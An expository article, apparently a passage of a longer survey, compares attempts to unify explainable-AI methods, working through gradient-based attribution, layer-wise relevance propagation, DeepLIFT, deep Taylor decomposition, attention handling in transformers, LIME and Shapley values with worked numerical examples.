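# Can one formal language describe all explainable AI methods? The unified notations attempted so far

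## What are explanation methods, and what would a common language for them have to do?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. A trained model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, a list of features such as a person's income or the brightness of a pixel, and returns a prediction. A modern neural network has millions or billions of parameters, and a person who read them all would learn very little about why one input got the prediction it did. An explanation method is a procedure that takes a model, usually with an input, and returns something meant to explain the model's behaviour. Researchers have published dozens of explanation methods, and most have their own mathematics.

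People affected by automated decisions also have a stake in explanations. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on a judgment, describes a case in Austria where a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The Court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the score and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. For decisions based on certain high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), but neither text prescribes a method for producing them.

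### A loan model with nothing to hide

A model with three features is enough to bring out many of the disagreements between methods. A bank approves a loan if the applicant has sufficient income and also has either collateral or a guarantor. Write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for income, collateral and guarantor, each 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. Then

$$f(a,b,c) = a(b + c - bc).$$

The bracket equals 1 when at least one of $b$ and $c$ is 1; subtracting $bc$ avoids counting an applicant with both twice. The model approves three of the eight possible applicants. We want to explain its prediction of 1 for the applicant with all three features, $(1,1,1)$. We compare this applicant with one who has none of them, $(0,0,0)$, and gets 0.

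Although this model can be read in full, different explanation methods will give different answers about why it approved $(1,1,1)$, because collateral and guarantor can substitute for each other. Whether the guarantor "mattered" depends on what one assumes happens to the collateral, and this assumption differs between methods.

The choice of formula also matters, because the polynomial has values at points that match no real applicant, such as one with half a guarantor, and methods that use gradients rely on those values. The function $a \cdot \max(b,c)$ agrees with $f$ on all eight real applicants, so a method that queries only real applicants cannot distinguish the two. But at $(1, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ it gives $\tfrac12$, while $f$ gives $\tfrac34$.

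### The families of methods

Attribution methods give each feature a number for how much it contributed to a prediction. Some compute these numbers from gradients, some by removing features, and some as Shapley values, which average a feature's added contribution over all orders in which features can be added. Surrogate methods fit a simple model, often a linear one, to imitate the original, either everywhere or only near one input. The best-known example, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), is also an attribution method because it reports its linear model's weight for each feature.

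Rule-based methods return conditions, such as an abductive explanation, which is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that receives a different prediction. For an applicant rejected by a bank, it would be a similar application that the bank would have accepted.

Concept methods relate a prediction to properties that people recognise but that are not input features, such as stripes in a photograph. Prototype methods relate a prediction to typical examples. Analyses of a network's internals, often called mechanistic interpretability, study its weights and intermediate values (activations) to try to work out which parts perform each step of the computation.

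The boundaries between these categories are loose. Some researchers group sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a larger set of features of which few are active at once, with concepts, while others group them with internals. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the foundations of the field, also lists data attribution, which traces a prediction back to training examples, and the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out. It distinguishes all of these "post-hoc" methods from models simple enough to need no separate explanation.

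Attribution has a few terms that come up constantly. A baseline is the reference input against which a method compares a prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest a black image for vision models and a zero vector for text. With baseline $x'$ and attributions $A_1, \dots, A_n$, completeness is the property that the attributions add up to the change in the prediction:

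$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

In the loan model the three numbers must therefore add up to 1, but there are infinitely many ways to divide that total. The choice of baseline is also open, and changing it changes the question. If the baseline is $(1,0,0)$, an applicant with income but no security, the total is still 1, but both applicants now have income, so only collateral and guarantor can account for the approval.

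### Words without agreed meanings

A common complaint about XAI is that its basic terms mean different things to different authors. *The Tower of Babel in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Schneeberger, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) found no agreement on "explanation", "explainability" or "interpretability" among researchers, or even in ethics guidelines, law and technical standards, where there is pressure to settle on definitions. The draft AI Act, for example, required high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" without defining the phrase. The paper's remedy was to collect the main definitions, ask their authors and conference participants to rate them for precision, clarity and comprehensiveness, and repeat the process until opinions converge.

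Researchers disagree about what kind of thing an explanation is, not only about how to word the definition. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) tabulates definitions of "explanation" from the literature. In one it is an approximation of a complex model, in another an assignment of causal responsibility, and in a third a collection of features that contributed to a decision. A model, a causal claim and a set of features are different kinds of object, so these definitions are not rival answers to one question. *XAI Handbook* itself defines explanation as the process of describing facts to help a person understand something about them, and interpretation as the step that gives the description a meaning.

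Later definitions have not converged. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, notes the "terminological inconsistency" and uses "explainability" as an umbrella term. ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft defined an explanation as a result, whereas Palacio and colleagues define it as a process. The draft also allowed a person to reach an interpretation by observation alone, without a prior explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reserves "interpretable" for transparent models and ties "explainable AI" to approximate second models and measures of variable importance, so counterfactuals do not clearly fit either term. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) identifies three positions still in use: interpretability is a precondition of explainability, explainability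 implies interpretability, or the words are synonyms.

Practitioners are also split on terminology. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language-processing models. Seven treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable. The researchers in the sample used the terms less consistently than the people in industry, and several interviewees said the lack of formalism was an obstacle to using the methods. Fifteen interviews are too few to estimate how common these views are across the field, but the pattern fits a larger study by Moshkovitz and colleagues, who had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By the model's count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11%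 formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve.

Even "completeness" has a second meaning. Moshkovitz and colleagues use it for whether an explanation covers enough of the model's relevant behaviour for its purpose, and a list of attributions can add up perfectly without doing so. Researchers could vote on which meaning to keep, but they need something closer to mathematics to determine whether two methods with different formulas compute the same thing, or whether one answers a question that the other cannot express.

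### Three things that go by the name of unification

The term "unified framework" may refer to a shared vocabulary, a shared formula with slots to fill, or a formal language. These differ a good deal in what people can do with them.

A shared vocabulary describes every method under the same headings. Palacio and colleagues use headings for what a method takes in and puts out (philosophers' explanandum and explanans), how it gets from one to the other, and whether its output supports a causal reading. They applied these headings to LIME, to SHAP (a method built on Shapley values) and to MDNet, a medical imaging network that writes a diagnosis and highlights part of the image for each word. Their entries show that MDNet draws on the network's internal activations, while LIME and SHAP use only inputs and predictions. But the entries for LIME and SHAP are nearly identical, with the same inputs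 and the same kind of output, and under procedure they record only that SHAP fits its linear model to a unique solution. This isn't enough to work out when the two methods return the same numbers.

A shared formula can do that. Take any path $\gamma$ that leads from the baseline, $\gamma(0) = x'$, to the input, $\gamma(1) = x$, and define

$$A_i(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\, \gamma_i'(t)\, dt.$$

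The path is the slot, the part of the formula that changes from one method to another. A straight line gives integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, and other paths give other methods. When the attributions are summed, the chain rule turns the integrand into the derivative of $f(\gamma(t))$, so the total is $f(x) - f(x')$. Every method of this form therefore satisfies completeness for a smooth model, whatever the path.

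The slot also shows where the methods differ. As *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes, other paths keep the properties that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan wanted, except possibly symmetry, which requires that features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal attributions. Collateral and guarantor are interchangeable in the loan model, but a path that switches on the collateral first may give them different attributions. No choice of path makes the formula return a rule or a counterfactual, so it cannot describe methods that produce those.

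A formal language has a syntax, which determines which expressions are well formed, and a semantics, which determines what those expressions mean. A toy version for the loan model might allow expressions of the form "$S$ suffices", where $S$ is a set of features. The syntax rules out "approval suffices", because approval is not a feature. Under the semantics, "$S$ suffices" is true exactly when the model approves every applicant who matches $(1,1,1)$ on the features in $S$. Unlike a formula with a slot, a language that also has "and", "not" and "for every" lets people build questions for which no one has designed a method, and its semantics already fixes the answers.

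Some papers try to build such a language for explanations in general. In *Abstracting general syntax for XAI after decomposing explanation sub-components*, Wormald, Maldaner and colleagues present their Qi-Framework as a syntax that would do for explanations what programming languages did for software. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) ties its language more closely to the model, because the smallest expressions attach a hypothesis and its evidence to a part of the model's computation. Larger explanations combine smaller ones, and the semantics consists of the methods for verifying the evidence. The paper also defines an explanation relative to an audience, a language and a purpose, which a path integral does not include.

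### Four tests

Relabelling existing methods is easy, so a proposed common language needs tests that a relabelling would fail.

1. Does it cover the methods?
2. Does it keep apart methods that say different things?
3. Does it prove something that was not visible before?
4. Can other people use it and reach the same description?

It is easy to cover almost the whole field with a useless statement, such as "every method maps a model and an input to an output". It also matters which methods a framework covers. In the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 31% dealt with concepts, 19% with mechanistic interpretability and 18% with feature attribution, with some overlap. In their separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 24 had used feature attribution, spread over 16 techniques. A language for attribution alone would serve most of those users but miss most of the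 current research.

Zhong says that a shared account must preserve the differences between techniques, and broad frameworks are most at risk of failing to do this. Suppose one method reports what happens to the loan if only the guarantor drops out, and another divides the total change from $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$ among the three inputs. Both return three numbers about the same applicant, so a notation that records only the input $(1,1,1)$ and those numbers doesn't show that the two methods measure different things.

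A serious objection to demanding proof is that many existing methods may be broken, in which case theorems that generalise them are wasted effort. Moshkovitz and colleagues raise this objection against their own position and reply that foundations need not consist of theorems about existing methods. Another reply is that a proof about a shared form can show that a whole family of methods must fail in some way, so people can stop inventing new members of it.

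People who propose a framework almost never check whether others would use it to describe a method the same way. Zhong fitted attribution, surrogate, counterfactual, concept and several other kinds of method into one scheme, but coded all the mappings alone, and says that the comparison tests only what the scheme can describe, not whether the explanations are good. A simple check would be to give two people the same method and framework and compare their descriptions. Moshkovitz and colleagues did something like this for their literature survey, answering a random 25 of the language model's questions by hand and agreeing with it on 88%. Two people using a formula can at least compute the attributions and see whether they match, but two people using a vocabulary first have to agree on, say, whether the altered inputs that LIME generates are part of what it takes in or part of how it works.

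## When do gradient and backpropagation methods compute the same thing?

A neural network computes its prediction in layers of small units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$. For unit $j$,

$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ji} x_i + b_j, \qquad x_j = \sigma(z_j).$$

A common choice of $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which returns $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, works backward through the layers to find the slope of the output with respect to every input in a single pass. Many attribution methods reuse this backward pass, and some alter its rules. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that four methods with quite different published formulas are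 closely related, and proved when some of them give the same results.

### The four methods

Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by the model's slope at the input:

$$A_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

To show why the multiplication matters, Ancona and colleagues imagine a person whose capital in ten years will be $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But multiplying each slope by the amount invested gives 105,000 and 10,000, so the first investment accounts for most of the capital.

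Integrated Gradients, the straight-line case of the path integral introduced earlier, uses the average slope between the baseline $x'$ and the input:

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt.$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the prediction, divides it among the units of the layer below, and repeats this until it reaches the inputs. Write $r_j$ for the share, or relevance, of unit $j$. Under the $\varepsilon$-rule, a unit's share depends on how much it contributed to each weighted sum above it:

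$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\; r_j.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero. Since $z_j$ includes the bias, the bias also receives some of the relevance, and that part never reaches the inputs.

DeepLIFT runs the network on both the input and the baseline, and divides up the difference between the two predictions. With primes for values from the baseline run, its Rescale rule is

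$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}(x_i - x'_i)}{z_j - z'_j}\; r_j.$$

The biases cancel in $z_j - z'_j$, so the inputs receive the whole difference.

### A slot at every nonlinearity

By the chain rule, the slope of the output with respect to input $i$ is a sum over all paths through the network from that input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights and of the slopes $\sigma'(z)$ at the units it passes through. Ancona and colleagues keep the paths and the weights but replace $\sigma'$ with some other function $g$:

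$$\frac{\partial^g f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{\text{paths } p}\;\prod_{(k\to l)\in p} w_{lk}\,g(z_l).$$

To get LRP from this, start at the output, where the relevance is the unit's own value. Now suppose that every unit in some layer has relevance $r_j = x_j D_j$, where $D_j$ is the modified slope of the output with respect to that unit. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough to ignore, a unit in the layer below receives

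$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j}\,\sigma(z_j)\,D_j = x_i\sum_j w_{ji}\,\frac{\sigma(z_j)}{z_j}\,D_j = x_i D_i.$$

The same pattern therefore holds at every layer, with $g(z) = \sigma(z)/z$. It also holds for DeepLIFT, with differences in place of values.

| Method | Multiplies | Factor at each nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $x_i$ | $\sigma'(z)$ |
| $\varepsilon$-LRP | $x_i$ | $\sigma(z)/z$ |
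| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | $x_i - x'_i$ | $(\sigma(z)-\sigma(z'))/(z-z')$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $x_i - x'_i$ | $\sigma'(z)$, with the whole gradient averaged along the line |

Integrated Gradients fits a little less neatly than the other methods. It multiplies the slopes along each path through the network and then averages the products, whereas DeepLIFT averages the slope at each unit and then multiplies the averages, which usually gives a different result. "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions", the paper that introduced SHAP, also includes DeepLIFT and LRP in its framework, but through a different shared form.

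Ancona and colleagues' version also made the methods easier to implement. A programmer can compute $\varepsilon$-LRP by overriding the gradient of the nonlinearity in a few lines of code, calling the ordinary gradient function and multiplying the result by the input.

### Conditions for equality

For a ReLU, $\sigma(z)/z$ is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is also its slope. So $\varepsilon$-LRP equals gradient times input on any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, with or without biases.

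Ancona and colleagues also proved that $\varepsilon$-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and every nonlinearity satisfies $\sigma(0)=0$, as ReLU and tanh do. Every unit is then 0 in the baseline run, so subtracting the baseline values changes nothing. The sigmoid doesn't meet this condition because $\sigma(0)=0.5$. At $z = 0.01$, the LRP ratio $\sigma(z)/z$ is about 50, while the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. In their experiments on handwritten digits, $\varepsilon$-LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions with sigmoid units.

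They offered evidence rather than a proof for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. They drew random sets of features and measured how well the sum of a set's attributions tracked the change in the output when they set those features to zero. The two methods behaved almost identically on most of the image and text models, but not on a recurrent network with multiplicative gates.

In a ReLU network without biases, all four methods give exactly the same result if the baseline is zero. Multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the value of every unit by that number and leaves the same units on, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input. The average gradient along that line therefore equals the gradient at the input.

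### How one bias splits the methods

For example, suppose a single unit computes $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$. The weighted sum plus bias is $-1$ at the baseline $(0,0)$ and 2 at the input $(2,1)$, so the output rises from 0 to 2.

- **Gradient times input:** the slopes are 2 and $-1$, which gives $(4,-1)$.
- **$\varepsilon$-LRP:** the contributions to the sum are 4, $-1$ and, from the bias, $-1$. The output and the sum are both 2, so each contribution keeps its value and the features get $(4,-1)$.
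- **Integrated Gradients:** at a fraction $t$ of the way along the line, the sum is $3t-1$. The unit is off for the first third of the line and on for the rest, which gives $\tfrac23(4,-1) = (\tfrac83,-\tfrac23)$.
- **DeepLIFT:** the output rises by 2 while the sum rises by 3. The ratio is $\tfrac23$ and the result is again $(\tfrac83,-\tfrac23)$.

Gradient times input uses the slope at $(2,1)$ as though the unit had been on all the way from zero, so its attributions add up to 3, one more than the output. The $\varepsilon$-LRP attributions also add up to 3, because the method assigns the remaining $-1$ to the bias. The attributions from Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT add up to 2, equal to the output, so only these two methods satisfy completeness here.

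A bias doesn't always make the methods disagree. If the bias were $+1$, the unit would be on along the whole line from the baseline to the input, and all four methods would give $(4,-1)$. They disagree in the original example because the bias keeps the unit off at the baseline, and the unit switches on partway to the input.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, states the equality of $\varepsilon$-LRP and gradient times input only for ReLU networks without biases, apparently because it defines LRP with a denominator that leaves out the bias. On the unit above, this version divides the output of 2 in proportion to 4 and $-1$ and gives $(\tfrac83,-\tfrac23)$, which matches DeepLIFT instead of gradient times input. Both statements of the equality are correct for their own version of LRP, but two papers that report "LRP" may use different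 versions and get different numbers.

Sarpong and Commey also say that DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients coincide in the limit of small input changes, for networks that have only linear layers and monotone nonlinearities, with no skip connections or attention. This guarantee is weak because every average slope is close to the ordinary slope over a tiny step, but in practice the step may run from a black image to a photograph.

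Two layers are enough to separate DeepLIFT from Integrated Gradients. Consider

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 1\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$

which have the same output for every input. At $(3,1)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $(\tfrac32,-\tfrac12)$ for both. DeepLIFT gives $(\tfrac32,-\tfrac12)$ for the first network and $(2,-1)$ for the second. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan used this pair to argue for implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. Sarpong and Commey list the Rescale rule as having this property, but the pair is a counterexample.

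Even a method that avoids all these problems returns only one number per feature. Ancona and colleagues proved that attributions can add up to the effect of setting features to zero, for every set of features, only if the model behaves linearly. In the loan model, removing either the collateral or the guarantor alone doesn't change the approval, but removing both does. Their attributions would each have to be 0 and also add up to 1. Gradient times input gives $(1,0,0)$ for income, collateral and guarantor, while Integrated Gradients gives $(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$.

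### Deep Taylor decomposition: a theory that permits too much

The modified gradient describes what LRP computes, but it gives no reason to prefer $\sigma(z)/z$ to some other ratio. Deep Taylor decomposition was meant to supply the reason. (The later framework of Taylor interactions expands the whole model instead, and has a different purpose.)

A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space. If $\tilde x$ lies in the same region as $x$, then

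$$f(x) = f(\tilde x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde x)\,(x_i - \tilde x_i).$$

If $\tilde x$ is also a root point, meaning $f(\tilde x) = 0$, the terms of the sum add up to the whole prediction. Finding a useful root point for a deep network is hard, so deep Taylor decomposition works layer by layer. It treats the relevance of each unit as a function of the layer below, picks a root point for that function, and expands the function around that point. Different ways of picking the root point give different LRP rules.

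Even the single unit from before has a whole line of roots, $2x_1 - x_2 = 1$, and three natural choices of root give three different explanations.

| How to choose the root | Root point | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest point on the line ($w^2$-rule) | $(1.2,\,1.4)$ | $(\tfrac85,\,\tfrac25)$ |
| Reduce only features with positive weight ($z^+$-rule) | $(1,\,1)$ | $(2,\,0)$ |
| Move straight towards zero | $(\tfrac23,\,\tfrac13)$ | $(\tfrac83,\,-\tfrac23)$ |

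All three add up to 2, but the contribution of $x_2$ is positive in one, negative in another and zero in the third. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 comes from some root on the line. Choosing a root within the layer's range of possible inputs, as the developers advise, rules out some pairs but leaves infinitely many.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, showed that stacking layers makes this worse. If each root point stays the same when the layer's input changes slightly, the recursion reduces to the network's ordinary gradient multiplied by $x - \tilde x$, plus a constant. This is gradient times input again, although deep Taylor decomposition was meant to be more stable than the gradient.

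Now suppose the root $\tilde a(a)$ depends on the activation $a$. The relevance of $a$ contains the factor $a - \tilde a(a)$, and the next step of the recursion differentiates it, which gives $1 - \tilde a'(a)$. The theory restricts the root's value but not its derivative. At $a = 2$, for example, the functions $\tilde a(a) = 1$ and $\tilde a(a) = 1 + 5(a-2)$ both give the root 1, but the first multiplies what passes to the layer below by 1 and the second by $-4$. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of root functions can justify any explanation.

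They also proved that a valid root must lie in the same linear region as the layer's input for the rest of the network, and that the usual shortcut rules don't ensure this. They tested the rules on 1,000 inputs to a small three-layer network with random weights. For one common rule, the $\gamma$-rule, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, when all of them should have. This refutes any claim that the rules always follow the theory, but a test on one untrained network can't show how often they violate it in practice.

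Sixt and colleagues had earlier found that the $z^+$-rule produces nearly the same heatmap whichever class it is explaining, because its backward pass multiplies matrices with no negative entries, and their product quickly loses almost all its information about the later layers. Arras and colleagues (2022) replied that the rule's heatmaps did highlight the right objects on a visual question-answering task, and suggested that the problem might matter only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf then trained a similar model and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The heatmap looked the same when they asked for an explanation of a wrong answer, but changed when they changed the question. They traced this change to the way the architecture feeds the question into the image features. The heatmaps could therefore highlight the right object without depending on the answer.

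Another defence is to use different rules for different layers, which makes heatmaps vary with the class. Sixt and Landgraf accept this, but reply that the heatmaps still ignore much of the later convolutional layers and that the theory doesn't determine which rule each layer should use.

No one seems to have directly rebutted their theoretical argument, and LRP researchers have mostly kept using deep Taylor decomposition. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) describes it as a frequent source of LRP rules. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) also starts from it, and drops the bias term on the grounds that a constant carries no information specific to the input. The ReLU example is a reason to be careful about dropping the bias, since LRP gave $(4,-1)$ or $(\tfrac83,-\tfrac23)$ depending on how a constant was treated.

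*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tries a different foundation, starting from the $\alpha\beta$-rule, which neither earlier theory fully covers. This rule divides relevance separately among positive and negative contributions and weights the two groups by $\alpha$ and $-\beta$. Ancona and colleagues' form excludes it because the form only allows changes at the nonlinearity, while the $\alpha\beta$-rule changes the connections. Deep Taylor decomposition justified only the special case $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$, the $z^+$-rule.

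The 2026 paper describes the backward pass as a game in which two players move from the output towards the inputs, and each decides at every unit whether to stop or go on. One version of the game yields the gradient and another yields the full $\alpha\beta$ family. Both results are exact theorems for ReLU networks, but the paper concedes that a network's architecture does not determine which game to play. So the freedom that Sixt and Landgraf objected to remains, although it is now easier to see.

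A more direct fix is to put a slot on every connection. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) does this for two more LRP rules and still combines the pieces using the chain rule.

### Does the shared form survive attention?

Ancona and colleagues excluded networks that multiply activations together. For a product $uv$, the slope with respect to $u$ is $v$, so gradient times input credits $uv$ to each factor and hands out twice the output. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are full of such products. An attention layer computes

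$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ represents the $i$-th token (a word or part of one), and the weights $p_{ij}$ also depend on the input.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) deals with this by treating the weights as constants during the backward pass, so the layer is linear and the usual LRP rule applies. In code, this is gradient times input with a "stop-gradient" on the weights, which keeps their values but sets their derivatives to zero. The paper does the same for the rescaling step in layer normalization, which also prevents the relevance scores from adding up to the output.

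AttnLRP, a 2024 method from Achtibat and colleagues, instead uses deep Taylor decomposition to split relevance between both factors, then passes the attention weights' share back through the softmax that produces them (*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, 2025). For a product $uv$, freezing $u$ gives the credits $(0,\,uv)$, while an equal split gives $(uv/2,\,uv/2)$. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also gives the equal split for a bare product, but not for a whole attention layer.

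The difference affects what an explanation can show. If a method treats the attention weights as constants, a word that matters only because it directs attention to another word gets no credit.

Both approaches fit into a modified backward pass. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) lists its LRP rules as small edits to a transformer's code. With $\mathrm{sg}$ for stop-gradient, the edit for an activation function $\sigma$ is

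$$\tilde a = a\cdot \mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{\sigma(a)}{a}\right).$$

Its value is $\sigma(a)$ and its derivative is $\sigma(a)/a$, the ratio that Ancona and colleagues found for $\varepsilon$-LRP. For products, the edit is $\tfrac12 a + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{sg}(a)$, which removes the double counting by halving the slope of each factor. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) likewise writes LRP for transformers as the input times a modified gradient, which equals $\varepsilon$-LRP up to a rescaling of each layer.

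*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) applies stop-gradients to the softmax, the normalization and the activation functions. The output doesn't change, but the decoder becomes a linear function at the given input.

So the shared form still applies, but with more slots, and most of the equalities fail. Many transformers use the activation function GELU, which is $z$ multiplied by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The LRP ratio is that probability, so it never grows without bound as it does for the sigmoid. But it differs from GELU's slope, so $\varepsilon$-LRP no longer exactly matches gradient times input, even before attention is considered.

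"LRP" also refers to several different calculations on transformers. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied LRP rules inside the attention blocks but not to the ordinary layers between them. *Revisiting LRP* argues that the existing rules miss the contribution of each token's position.

Tests have not shown that one treatment of attention is best. *Playing the Network Backward* compared methods on an image transformer. Its own method, which holds the attention weights fixed, put 71% of the attribution inside the object's outline. That fell to 62% when the full gradient passed through the attention block. AttnLRP, which propagates through the softmax, put 64% inside the outline but was better at finding the pixels whose removal lowered the model's score. The methods' other settings also differ, so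 attention may not explain the whole gap.

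## Can every method that removes features be written in one form?

Gradient methods need a model with informative gradients, which a decision tree doesn't have. Another way to explain a prediction is by removing some features and seeing how the prediction changes. This works with any model, but most models need a complete input, so every such method needs a rule for filling in the missing values. The rule defines a value function $v$, where $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the subset $S$ are treated as known.

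The simplest rule for the loan model sets each missing feature to 0. For the applicant with all three features, $v$ is then 1 for {income, collateral}, {income, guarantor} and the full set, and 0 for the other five subsets. All methods that use this rule start from the same eight numbers but summarize those numbers differently.

### LIME and the Shapley value

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, condenses the numbers by fitting a linear model to them. It first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes many copies of the input with random parts switched off, runs the model on each copy, and looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

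$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(h(z)) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $z$ is a list of 1s and 0s that records which parts remain, and $h$ turns that list back into an input for the original model. The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies close to the original input. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation, and the penalty $\Omega$ keeps $g$ simple, usually by pushing most of them to zero.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. For $d$ features, feature $i$ receives

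$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when the features are added in random order. In the loan model, the three features can be added in six orders. Income completes the approval in the four orders where it comes second or third. Collateral completes it only in the order income, collateral, guarantor, and the guarantor completes it only in the order income, guarantor, collateral. The Shapley values are therefore $(\tfrac23, \tfrac16, \tfrac16)$.

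### The additive class and its uniqueness theorem

These two calculations look unrelated, but Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that the second is a special case of the first. They began by defining additive feature attribution methods as those whose explanation has the form

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i, \qquad z_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

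"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" places six existing methods in the class of additive feature attribution methods: LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP and three that estimate Shapley values. Shapley regression values retrain the model on every subset of the features. Shapley sampling values replace removed features with values from the training data, and Quantitative Input Influence does nearly the same.

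It's easy to belong to this class, because any list of numbers becomes such a $g$ once one adds a suitable constant. For example, $\varepsilon$-LRP gave $(4,-1)$ for the ReLU unit with a bias, whose output rose from 0 to 2. These attributions fit the form if $\phi_0 = -1$, although the unit's output at the baseline is 0. The substance of the framework is in the three properties that Lundberg and Lee then required:

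- **Local accuracy:** the constant and the attributions add up to the prediction $f(x)$.
- **Missingness:** a part that is already absent from the input gets 0.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its attribution doesn't fall.

In Lundberg and Lee's theorem, only the Shapley values have all three properties for a given $h$. The usual theorem in game theory also requires symmetry, which they argued was redundant here.

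*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample to that argument, and the loan model provides another. A procedure that always adds the features in the order income, collateral, guarantor, and credits each feature with whatever it adds at that point, returns $(0,1,0)$ and has all three properties. It violates symmetry, so the theorem holds once symmetry is also required.

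The condition "for a given $h$" matters more in practice, because $h$ contains the rule for filling in removed features and the theorem gives no basis for choosing one rule over another. Sarpong and Commey write that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

Lundberg and Lee also asked online workers to divide credit in two stories. In one, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough but only 2 for a patient with both. The Shapley values for the second patient are 1 and 1. In the other, three men answered five, four and zero questions, and together they won 5 dollars because the best of them had answered five. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. The workers' most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. But in both stories it was obvious what it meant for a symptom or a player to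 be absent, so the study tested how to divide credit, not how to remove a feature from a model.

### Which weights turn LIME into Shapley values?

LIME's own choice of weights is a heuristic, and with it the coefficients are generally not Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that they become Shapley values if one drops the penalty $\Omega$ and uses

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)},$$

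where $|z|$ is the number of parts that remain. They named the resulting method Kernel SHAP. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces $g$ to match the model exactly at both. It is also the same for small subsets as for large ones, whereas LIME favours copies that keep most of the input. With ten features, a subset of one or of nine counts 70 times as much as a subset of five.

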